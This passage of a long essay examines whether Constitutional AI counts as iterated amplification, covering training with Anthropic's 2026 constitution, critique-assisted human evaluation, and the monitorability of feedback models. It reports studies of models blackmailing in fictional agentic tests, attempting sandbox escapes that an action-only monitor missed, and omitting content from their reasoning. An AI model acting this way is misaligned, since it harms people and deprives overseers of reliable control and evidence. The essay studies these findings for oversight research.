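- The models saw few-shot examples, which are worked examples placed in the prompt ahead of the real task. Five of them demonstrate a critique and a revision, because without them a model sometimes wrote one when it should have written the other. Further examples demonstrate how to compare two answers.
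- The researchers wrote both sets of sixteen principles, and revised some of them after reading what the policies produced.
- Evaluators made the 18,409 choices behind the Elo scores. These did not train the policies, but they determined which method came out ahead.
- People wrote most of the text used in pretraining. The basic feedback model had no other training, so it had to learn there how people use words such as "harmful" and "ethical".

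The few-shot examples contain more human judgment than their number suggests. Six of them, all written by hand, show a model reasoning about which of two answers is better. In one, a user asks about the weakest points of the human body, and the model chooses the less detailed answer on the grounds that a harmless answer leaves out details of how to attack people. Each example has a slot for a principle, which the program fills at random, but the reasoning stays the same whichever principle appears. The examples therefore teach a model the format and a general sense of what a good answer looks like, more than they teach it to apply one principle differently from another.

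Pretraining's contribution is the hardest to trace. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that much of an assistant's behaviour came from pretraining patterns they did not directly control. Askell and colleagues also rely on pretraining in 2026. They write about Claude in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because they expect Claude, having learned from human writing, to normally reason with human concepts.

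### The 2026 constitution in training

Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with a long explanation of how it wants Claude to behave and why. In *Claude's new constitution*, its January 2026 announcement, the company says it uses the document at various stages of training, with methods that grew out of the Constitutional AI it first used for Claude in 2023. Claude uses the document to generate training data, including material that teaches a model what the constitution contains, conversations where it might be relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. The last two correspond to the two stages of the 2022 method.

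People are also no longer the only source of the constitution's wording. Askell wrote most of the document, but several Claude models commented on drafts, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the models provided first-draft text in many cases.

On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Askell explained that for supervised learning, a model can receive the whole constitution along with a conversation and think carefully about what the document implies for that case. Its answers then become training data. For reinforcement learning, the model can receive a couple of responses and reason at length about which fits the constitution better, and its judgment provides the reward. In 2022, by contrast, the feedback model saw one short principle at a time. In a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a lead author of the constitution who was speaking for himself,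 considered using the document to create and grade training data more important than giving it to a model as direct instructions.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe one such process step by step in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional scenarios where it works autonomously. At the time of the Claude 4 models, most of the training data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness came from ordinary chat, which did not prepare the models for such situations.

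For the new data, Claude invents a user who faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. It then writes an answer, using a prompt that encourages responses in line with the constitution. A new instance of Claude reads the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit that section better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the results, its rate of harmful actions, averaged over three test scenarios, fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. When they left out the rewriting step, the rate was 19 percent.

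Revision thus accounted for most of the gain. The prompt for the first drafts already included guidance from the constitution, so that guidance alone was not enough. However, Kutasov and colleagues removed the whole rewriting step, not just the text that guided it, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the constitution from that of a careful second pass.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution, written by Claude in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent. In 2022, by contrast, the policy learned from rewritten answers and scores but never from the text of the principles. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce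 a long description of its values that was not in its prompt, before Anthropic published the constitution. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the description in training. The published version is more than 35,000 tokens long.

Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied their techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. Neither their account nor the others specify how much data each method contributes to a production model, what share of comparisons still comes from people, how much of the reward depends on the constitution, or whether a separate preference model is still trained on Claude's rankings before reinforcement learning begins. Askell expected Anthropic to release more about the training at some point. The constitution applies only to the mainline, general-access Claude models. Anthropic also has models built for specialised uses that do not fully fit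 it.

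## Does Constitutional AI count as amplification?

By the five conditions, the 2022 version of Constitutional AI carried out about one step of amplification and then stopped. A model with a written principle and some extra computation produced better training data than it would have produced alone, and another model learned from that data. But people gave nearly all their direction in advance, and Bai and colleagues never put the improved model to work as a supervisor. The two stages fall short in different places:

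| Condition | Critique and revision | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | Mostly: the helpful-only model does every step, but a pretrained model learns from the result | Loosely: the policy writes both answers, but a different model judges them |
| Advantage | Yes for harmlessness, at some cost in helpfulness | Yes, on indirect evidence |
| Human direction | Partly, through a fixed sequence of steps and sixteen principles | Weakly, through sixteen principles and a few worked examples |
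| Repetition | No | No |
| Preservation | Untested | Untested |

### Answering again with a critique in view

Christiano and colleagues described how copies of a model, X, could help choose between transit designs. They suggested that a final copy could use the other copies' answers to subquestions to answer the main question. This answer only had to be better than one from a copy that had not seen the subanswers, and X could learn from the difference.

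Critique and revision fit this description well. The helpful-only model drafts an answer to the shoplifting question, criticises the draft, and uses the draft and the critique to write a revision. The critique corresponds to a subanswer and the revision to the final answer. These steps happen in sequence, but Christiano and colleagues allowed for copies that start only after others have finished. The finetuned model then learns to give the revised answer directly, which is distillation.

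The choice of which model to finetune slightly complicates the composite condition. The abstract of the 2022 paper describes finetuning "the original model" on the revisions, but the method section specifies a pretrained model, which lacks the helpfulness training of the model that wrote the revisions. The two are closely related, because Anthropic made the helpful-only model by training a pretrained one directly. Starting again from the pretrained model changes little, provided that the newly trained model would do the critiquing in the next round.

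Whether the revisions are better depends on the goal. On red-team prompts, harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell. A preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also gave higher scores after each revision, so the composite had an advantage by that combined standard. This advantage differs from the one in the permutation task, where H and the copies could compute powers that X could not. The helpful-only model could presumably already have declined to give advice on shoplifting if asked to.

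Bai and colleagues tested how much the critique contributed. They had models of several sizes revise their answers with and without first writing a critique, and scored all the revisions with one 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on human harmlessness comparisons. Small models did better with a critique. For large models, the researchers report no noticeable difference in the text, but write in the chart caption that critiques were always slightly better. In samples from the largest model, they found some reasonable critiques and many that were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally more harmless than the drafts. They kept the critiques for their main experiments because these might make the model's reasoning more transparent, though the frequent errors weaken that rationale.

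The 2018 argument depends on almost exactly this comparison, between a copy that sees the subanswer and one that does not. In the largest models, the subanswer added almost nothing. Most of the advantage therefore came from showing the model a finished draft and asking it to remove the harmful parts. That still counts as amplification, since it uses an extra call to the model and an instruction that a person wrote, but it is a weak form. It gives little reason to expect that a model's critiques will help it reach answers it could not reach otherwise.

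The test does not separate the effect of the principle from that of a second attempt, because both versions included a request that named the faults to remove. The preference model was also less reliable at high scores, which may have hidden a real difference between the best revisions. Bai and colleagues hoped that critiques would help with subtle harms, which an average score over red-team prompts might not reflect.

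### Choosing between two answers

The preference stage resembles the 2018 shortest-route task, in which H compared two possible first steps and returned the better one. In Constitutional AI, the finetuned model writes two answers and the feedback model picks one. If the feedback model takes the place of H, the composite is a judge and two copies of the learner.

Such a composite can outperform the learner even with a mediocre judge. Suppose the policy gives a harmless answer 60 percent of the time, and the judge picks correctly 80 percent of the time when only one of two answers is harmless. Both answers are harmless in 36 percent of pairs, and exactly one is in 48 percent. The chosen answer is therefore harmless about 74 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if the judge picked at random.

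However, the policy learns to get high scores from a preference model trained on the feedback model's choices, rather than to copy the chosen answers. This stage resembles what Hubinger calls approval-based amplification, and it shares the weakness that training can reward the policy for exploiting the judge. But in Hubinger's version the judge is a person who consults the current model. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model was a pretrained model or, when it reasoned before choosing, the helpful-only model. Both existed before the policy and stayed the same as it improved.

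Crowdworkers found the policy more harmless after this stage than before it, but this is only indirect evidence of an advantage because they rated the trained policy, not the composite. The 438-pair test adds some support, because larger models judged considerably better when they reasoned first. Critiques, by contrast, helped small models but hardly affected large ones. Perhaps a large model needs only the request to remove harmful content, whereas choosing between two imperfect answers takes more reasoning. Whatever the reason, extra reasoning more plausibly contributes to the advantage in judging than in rewriting.

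### A judge in place of the person

The most serious objection to counting Constitutional AI as amplification is that no person takes part while it produces its harmlessness labels. Christiano and colleagues wrote that a human must be involved, because the objective exists only in how the human coordinates the copies of the model.

One can reply that using a model in place of a human should not disqualify Constitutional AI, because "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" (2018) also used stand-ins. Its training data came from H', the model that predicted H's decisions, and H itself was an algorithm in the experiments.

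But H' and the feedback model were trained differently. H' learned from transcripts of what H did, and it kept learning as H answered new questions. If H began to give more weight to riders' waiting times, later transcripts would include the change and H' would learn it. The feedback model never learned from anyone's harmlessness comparisons, apart from a handful of worked examples in its prompt. The helpful-only model had learned from human comparisons, but only about helpfulness. If Anthropic's researchers changed their minds about what was harmful, they had to rewrite the principles or the examples and hope that the model would apply the new wording as they intended. They did rewrite some principles when the policies became preachy, so they could make corrections, but the process was slow and depended on someone noticing the problem.

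A defender could answer that pretraining supplies the missing imitation of people. A pretrained model has learned to predict a huge amount of human writing, including many moral judgments, so it already imitates people roughly. The principle then specifies whom to imitate, such as "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". On this view, the feedback model is an H', and the H it imitates is a type of person.

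Developers can check H' by asking H the same question and comparing the answers, and they can retrain H' where the two differ. They can't check a feedback model this way when its standard is a type of person, because there is no specific person to ask. They can ask several people whether the model's verdict is wise and ethical, but those people may disagree, and the method doesn't specify whose answer counts. The permutation rule avoided this problem because it determined every step, while "choose the less harmful response" leaves the feedback model to decide what harm is and how much of it matters.

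Human direction is therefore present but weak. It is somewhat stronger in critique and revision, where people fixed the order of the steps and named the faults to remove, than in the comparisons, where the judge weighs everything at once. As future work, Bai and colleagues suggested strengthening it by training models to imitate the explanations people give when they evaluate AI behaviour, using a small number of very good examples. A judge trained this way would be much closer to H'.

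### What is missing: subquestions and a second round

Constitutional AI does not break problems into parts, but this does not disqualify it as amplification, because Christiano and colleagues listed delegation through subquestions as a design decision. They also noted that solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole.

Still, "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" relies on decomposition to explain why amplification should work on tasks too large for one person. In its transit design example, copies of the model X examine costs, risks and different groups of riders so that no single copy has to make a "snap judgment" about the design. A feedback model that reads two answers and predicts the letter A or B makes that kind of judgment. Reasoning first makes the judgment less hasty, but one copy still has to consider the entire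 problem.

The program draws only one of the sixteen principles for each comparison, and no step combines several verdicts on the same pair, so the principles only resemble a decomposition of harmlessness into parts. They are blended only when the preference model learns from all the comparisons at once. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) instead trains a separate preference model for each moral principle. It points out that each principle in Constitutional AI has to be broad enough to cover most of what people mean by a good answer, whereas separate models allow narrow principles.

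Breaking a judgment down can also make it worse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly warns that a system working on a deeply nested subproblem may lack information about the goals behind it, and that a system combining the solutions may lack information about how they were produced. A single judge that sees the whole conversation can at least address the original question directly.

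The lack of repetition is a more serious objection to counting Constitutional AI as amplification. Bai and colleagues ran each stage once. The model revises an answer four times, but it doesn't change between revisions. The comparison stage starts with the improved model, which writes both answers but doesn't judge them. If it had also been the feedback model, this stage would have been close to a second round of amplification.

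Bai and colleagues proposed iterated "online" training as future work. The preference model would learn from new AI feedback on the policy's latest answers, so its scores would stay relevant as the policy changed, and the whole process could run automatically. This would not necessarily be amplification, because one fixed feedback model could provide all the new labels. The repetition condition requires the policy's progress to improve its supervision. Otherwise, a capable policy eventually becomes more capable than the model supervising it, which violates the 2022 paper's own requirement that the supervisor's ability keep up with the policy's. The experiments also could not test preservation, because they ran only one round.

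### Context distillation, expert iteration and stronger teachers

Constitutional AI is easy to confuse with context distillation, which Amanda Askell and other Anthropic researchers described in 2021. They gave a model a long prompt of conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then trained it to behave the same way without the prompt. For a context C and a text x, training minimises

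KL( p₀(x | C) ‖ p(x) )

where p₀ is the original model, p is the model in training, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The context improves the output, and the model learns to do without the context.

Putting the sixteen principles in a prompt and training a model on its first answers would be context distillation. Constitutional AI adds computation, because a model writes a draft and then revises it, or writes two answers for a judge to compare. This extra computation can matter a lot. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, most of the improvement came from having another instance of Claude rewrite the answers, and little came from the guidance in the prompt. Bai and colleagues had stopped using context distillation to prepare models for RLHF because reinforcement learning improved the models much more.

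Expert iteration, the family of methods that includes AlphaZero, unlike Constitutional AI, repeats its improvement step, with each better network improving the search. But expert iteration has an external objective, while Constitutional AI and amplification both have to get their standard of a good answer from people. In this respect, Constitutional AI is closer to amplification than AlphaZero is.

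Learning from a stronger teacher is different again, because the learner gains abilities that another model already had. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. This fails the composite condition because no copy of the learner does any of the judging. The models in the 2022 experiments all came from one series, so they were not learning from a more advanced system.

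### Borderline arrangements

A very short constitution may provide little human direction. If it consists of one line, "choose the less harmful answer", the judge and the two copies of the policy are still there, and the judge may well have an advantage, but the person has contributed little more than a topic. In some of their prompts, Lee and colleagues gave even less direction and simply asked which response was better. No clear boundary separates that question from a one-line principle, so the human direction condition has to be a matter of degree. A useful test is whether changing the line would change the verdicts in the way its author intended.

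When the feedback model is much larger than the policy, the method becomes more like learning from a stronger teacher. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using five different models as judges. Results varied substantially when only the judge changed, as one would expect if the policy takes on much of its judge's knowledge and preferences. Using a larger judge is a sensible way to train a small model, but the developer of the most capable model has no larger one to use. Scalable oversight, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it, works in the opposite direction, by enabling a weaker system to supervise a stronger one.

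Suppose a person rechecks one verdict in a hundred, or about 1,800 of the 182,831 comparisons from 2022. If the feedback model were wrong on 10 percent of pairs and the person were always right, correcting those labels would reduce the error rate only to 9.9 percent. The checks would be more useful for estimating the error rate, which they would do to within about 1.4 percentage points. Developers could also train the feedback model on the corrections, and it would then begin to resemble H'. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions recent work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with mathematical guarantees that the combination can recover people's preferences.

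Hubinger allows the model to replace the person for a fixed share of the time, so a small human share does not by itself rule out amplification. How the person does the checking matters more. In amplification, the person works with the model's help. Someone who rechecks verdicts without that help can correct only the mistakes that people can recognise on their own, and the method then can't correct more than ordinary human feedback can.

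### Rubrics judged item by item

Newer methods add the decomposition that Constitutional AI lacks by using a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response that the judge can assess separately. Malaquias Jr. and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prosa* that judging a single criterion is simpler than giving one score that covers everything. A related technique, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, splits coarse criteria into finer ones, much as H splits the cost of a transit system into construction, maintenance and disruption.

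Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics of 7 to 20 items, written by a model for each prompt. In one version, the judge marks each item as satisfied (1) or not (0), and a formula combines the marks:

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. People thus decided in advance how much each kind of consideration counts, which is the kind of human direction the transit example calls for.

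But a fixed formula can produce strange results. Suppose a rubric for the landlord question has one essential item (explaining normal wear and tear), two important ones (asking for an itemised list and using move-in photographs), one optional one (a friendly tone) and one pitfall (inventing laws). The weights total 3.6. An answer that never mentions wear and tear but satisfies everything else scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. An answer that explains wear and tear and invents no laws, but does nothing more, scores 0.53. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term "compensation" for cases like this, where easier criteria make up for a critical one that the response misses.

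Adding up the items also ignores the connections between them. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises simple sums because some criteria make sense only if the response meets others. An answer could earn credit for explaining a legal rule clearly even though it has the wrong rule. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that when scores are based on a judge's probabilities, the judge may separate good from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. If satisfying one item raises its score from 0.05 to 0.95 and satisfying another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the policy gains 4.5 times as much from the first, even though both have the same weight and the judge is right about both.

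Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, this improved scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The criteria helped, but the judge model weighed them better than the researchers' formula did. This fits poorly with amplification, because the person's values were supposed to determine the weighting. A fixed list of generic criteria, used for every prompt, did worse than rubrics written for each one. The 2022 principles were also generic, although harmlessness may need less tailoring than medical advice.

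Some systems reproduce still more of the 2018 design. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one that sends each criterion to a program if it can be checked exactly and to a model if it requires judgment, somewhat as H looked up single steps and asked X about the rest. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), the policy invents subtasks, delegates them to other agents, and evaluates the work with its own rubrics. The system thus decomposes tasks, and the learner helps supervise itself. But the rubrics are adjusted using verified outcomes, so the standard of success comes from outside, as in expert iteration. How to combine such a structure with goals that only people can define remains unsolved.

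### How researchers classify it

Much of the disagreement over classification comes from two meanings of "amplify". In a loose sense, Constitutional AI clearly amplifies human supervision because a few principles yield many training examples. In 2022, sixteen principles produced 182,831 comparisons. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company wanted to "magnify" a little careful human supervision into plentiful, reliable AI supervision, and lists extensions of Constitutional AI among its methods for scalable oversight. Ordinary RLHF, which Anthropic also gives as a promising example, would count as amplification in this sense too, because a preference model extends human comparisons to answers that nobody has rated. Christiano and colleagues used a stricter sense. They wanted better judgments than people or the model could give alone, and producing more judgments does not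 achieve that.

Surveys usually treat Constitutional AI and iterated amplification as related but separate methods. *AI Alignment* places RLAIF and iterated amplification on separate branches of scalable oversight. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) also separates them, listing amplification under decomposition and principle-guided feedback from a powerful model as another type. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes amplified oversight as using AI to assist human evaluation, and includes Constitutional AI as an example. Constitutional AI fits that description poorly, because its feedback model replaces the human evaluator of harmlessness rather than assisting one.

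Explicit denials that Constitutional AI counts as amplification are hard to find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) comes closest. It describes Constitutional AI as a change in where preference labels come from and places scalable oversight "one level up", where the question is whether people and models together can supervise problems that are too hard for people alone. The 2022 experiments did not address that question.

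Young (2026) makes the strongest claim in favour, in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*. The paper cites the 2018 paper as part of a line of work on recursive supervision, in which a system helps to generate its own training signal. In a passing remark in the review of related work, Young writes that RLAIF "can be seen as a tractable instance" of recursive supervision. The claim is right that the system helps to produce the signal, but it is less convincing about recursion. Young's mathematical account describes a single round of training, in which what the model has already learned about human values limits how good the result can be. Amplification was meant to raise that kind of limit every round by having each improved model help to supervise the next.

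## Critiques written to help a human judge

In Constitutional AI, one feedback model both finds the faults in two answers and decides how much they matter. A developer can instead have a model write a critique and a person make the judgment. If the critic points out that an answer to the tenant's question cites a law that doesn't exist, the rater can look the law up and then decide whether the false citation outweighs otherwise clear advice. That decision directly determines the training label, so this meets the human direction condition. The critique helps only if checking it is easier than finding the fault without it.

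### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained one model on human-written examples to summarise a particular aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Because one model did both tasks, the critiques drew on roughly the same knowledge as the summaries.

Paid labelers then listed every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted labelers found about 50 percent more flaws and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78 percent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 percent for labelers working alone.

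A longer list could mean only that people had accepted bad critiques. Saunders and colleagues therefore had some labelers write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw and record what it was. Other labelers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71 percent of the assisted critiques valid, against 73 percent of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. Still, even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took people about ten minutes at most.

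### Faults that a model detects but does not explain

A person can use only the faults that a critic puts into words. To see how much this leaves out, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities:

- Generating: the model writes one answer.
- Discriminating: the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates less likely to be flawed.
- Critiquing: the model writes two answers and criticises both. People judge how serious the valid criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious fault is kept.

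Choosing randomly between two answers would win 50 percent of comparisons against the model's ordinary answers, and choosing perfectly would win at most 75 percent. Choosing by discriminating or by critiquing generally improved on a single answer. For summaries, discriminating worked better than critiquing, and the gap stayed roughly constant as models got larger. On artificial tasks, discriminating did better on logic puzzles, but critiquing did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

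Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. Some of this knowledge may not be worth expressing. For example, a model might recognise a careless labeler's writing style and mark the answer down without finding a flaw in it.

The basic feedback model in Constitutional AI is a discriminator because it assigns probabilities to responses A and B without explaining them. Those probabilities can reflect everything the model detects, including cues that no reader would accept as a reason. A human judge with a critic loses some of that information but can reject bad reasons.

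### Bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried a harder task with CriticGPT, a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these rankings using RLHF. Because the contractors already knew about the inserted bugs, they could tell when a critique missed one.

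The contractors who reviewed code had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring errors, other contractors preferred the model's critiques to the human ones 63 percent of the time, without knowing who had written each critique.

Contractors who edited a critique from CriticGPT produced more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The edited reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than unassisted reviews did. The contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones.

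In this experiment, people mainly filtered out false criticisms. That would have been useful in the shoplifting example, where the third critique described an omission that wasn't there. There is weaker evidence that people add criticisms a critic has missed. They can notice faults that no principle mentions, as Anthropic's researchers did when their policies became preachy. But the researchers noticed this by reading the policies' replies, and someone who starts from a finished list of criticisms may search less widely for other faults.

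McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The critic had also chosen which answers the people with critiques reviewed, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show how much the critiques themselves helped people notice flaws.

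Neither OpenAI study trained a policy on the assisted judgments. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases. Jan Leike, who co-wrote both papers, described a more direct test in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). People had to say whether programs worked, without running them, and the researchers checked their answers against test results. People with the critic's help were right more often on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

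### Whether help makes people more accurate

Bowman and colleagues did find a clear gain in accuracy in a small 2022 experiment. In their design, called sandwiching, the model is better at a task than the participants but less reliable than experts. The researchers can then judge how well participants used the model by comparing their answers with the experts'. On specialised exam questions, participants averaged 57 percent alone and 75 percent with the model, while the model's best score by itself was 66 percent. On questions about a long story, with five minutes for each, the corresponding figures were 49, 77 and 67 percent.

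Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, and to ask for quotations that they could find in the story. However, they saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible for someone supervising an AI on an unsolved problem. Their confidence on the exam questions also rose from 54 to 80 percent, taking them from slightly underconfident to overconfident. Some accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little to check them.

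Those models are now old, and *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 study from Google DeepMind, used an AI that was already better than its human raters at the task, which was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several people.

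The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. In the 280 cases where confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, while people were right 71.3 percent of the time. Giving those cases to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When a separate group of people judged the same cases with the search results and quoted evidence that the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

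The kind of help made a large difference. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, and they did best when they saw only the evidence. This is a difficulty for critiques, because they state a conclusion as well as the evidence for it. A critic of the landlord answer might do better to show the rater the relevant statute than to say that the answer is wrong. But for many judgments about harm, there is no document to show. As raters gained practice, evidence alone stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help made it worse.

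Dividing the work by confidence would suit Constitutional AI, whose soft labels already record the feedback model's confidence. If a similar share of the 182,831 comparisons from 2022, about 15 percent, went to people, they would have about 26,700 to judge. At the speed of DeepMind's raters, around 25 an hour, judging each comparison once would take roughly 1,100 hours, compared with more than 7,000 for the full set.

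But this saving would leave some of the AI's errors unchecked by people. By the study's figures, the AI was wrong about some 236 sentences, and in about 125 of those cases its confidence was above the threshold for skipping human review. The experiment also relied on careful human raters for the correct answers. It shows that people and an AI can do better together on a task that people can judge with enough effort, but not what happens on tasks that people can't judge even with unlimited effort.

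### Amplified oversight

Google DeepMind calls this line of research amplified oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* explains that the more common term, scalable oversight, can also mean supervising many cases, whereas DeepMind wants to improve human judgment so that it still works when AI systems surpass experts. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from DeepMind, developers first use amplified oversight to obtain good judgments that take a lot of resources to produce, then approximate those judgments in training with fewer resources. Prompting a model, as in Constitutional AI, is one way to do the second step. The 2022 version of Constitutional AI used this kind of approximation without first producing the improved judgments.

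The same paper distinguishes amplified oversight from asking an AI to explain itself, because an explanation can be convincing but given in bad faith. DeepMind therefore planned to focus on debate, in which a second AI has an incentive to expose the first one's errors. Even then, a dishonest AI may be able to construct an argument so tangled that its opponent cannot find the faulty step. A single critic has no opponent, so only the human judge can catch a persuasive but false critique.

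Leike suggests that assistance could extend to very hard tasks because judging an answer should be easier than producing it, and judging a critique easier still. People could therefore supervise the critic, use it to supervise a more capable model, and train further assistants in the same way. Saunders and colleagues, including Leike, had pointed out that judging doesn't always get easier in this way. Judging a plan for solving climate change may require answering complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. Each subquestion is then about as hard to judge as the original.

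A forum post, *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, objects that the safety argument is circular. If a system is safe because a safe assistant helped to supervise it, someone must already have built a safe assistant. In Christiano's argument by induction, the first overseer is a person working alone, so the first step doesn't require a safe assistant. Bowman and colleagues' participants also benefited from an assistant they knew was unreliable, because they could check much of what it told them. The objection is stronger where people can't check the assistant's claims. The post suggests having people judge a system both with and without AI assistance, and deploying it only if it passes both tests. This would protect against a misleading assistant, but only on tasks that people can judge without help.

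### Reading a feedback model's reasoning

It would take less human labour to leave the verdicts to the feedback model and have people read a sample of its reasoning. The basic feedback model of 2022 wrote no reasoning. When a model did reason first, the letter it chose matched the answer named in its text, but this does not establish that its arguments led to that answer. The model could have been biased toward one answer from the start and produced arguments to match.

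The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies a broader version of this problem, which it calls monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. With an AI agent, investigators can check the commands it ran and the files it changed. A feedback model just picks a letter, so its written reasoning is almost the only evidence about any single verdict.

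That evidence is becoming less dependable. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these changes is in how much a model can do without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Choosing between two replies about shoplifting takes a person perhaps a minute. Mathematics is a different skill, but a model that can do this much without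 writing may not need written reasoning to make such a choice, and any reasoning it does write may not reflect how it chose.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, but reasoning about two short replies rarely runs that long. 凤凰网 notes that AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how common it is in ordinary use, so the tests do not show that feedback models hide their reasons. Still, the results make a sample of sensible-looking reasoning weaker evidence of sound judgment than it would have been with earlier models.

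Ignoring the reasoning is a poor alternative. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an AI can do), a monitor checked only the actions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model refused to attempt an escape in 64 percent of runs, but 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm. For earlier models, the rate of undetected success was below 15 percent.

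Developers can train models to write reasoning that is easier to check. Leike described an experiment with school mathematics problems that trained one model to write correct solutions a small verifier would accept, another to write wrong solutions it would accept, and the verifier to tell them apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became faster and more accurate. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate. However, the model that wrote the more readable solutions solved far fewer problems than it could have. Leike suggested letting a model think freely first and then write a separate solution for the reader. That could work for mathematics, where a solution's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But a separate explanation of a verdict about harm could sound reasonable even if the model reached the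 verdict for other reasons.

Planting faults in an answer provides a check that does not depend on the explanation. If someone deliberately makes an answer worse, the original should be preferred, even if nobody knows exactly how good it was. Leike proposed this for measuring progress in oversight, and it would also work on a feedback model. For example, an auditor could add a tip about avoiding security tags to an otherwise harmless reply about shoplifting and see whether the model picks the original. Leike cautions that it is quite difficult to make planted faults resemble natural ones, and auditors can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

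## Where the improvement comes from when a model judges itself

Suppose a feedback model passes every test with planted faults. If it is the same model as the policy, it is still hard to see how its verdicts could teach the policy anything. The doubt amounts to a short argument:

1. The model computes the labels itself, so they hold no information that it lacked.
2. Training on labels can improve a model only by giving it information that it lacked.
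3. Training on its own labels therefore cannot improve it.

### The perpetual-motion objection

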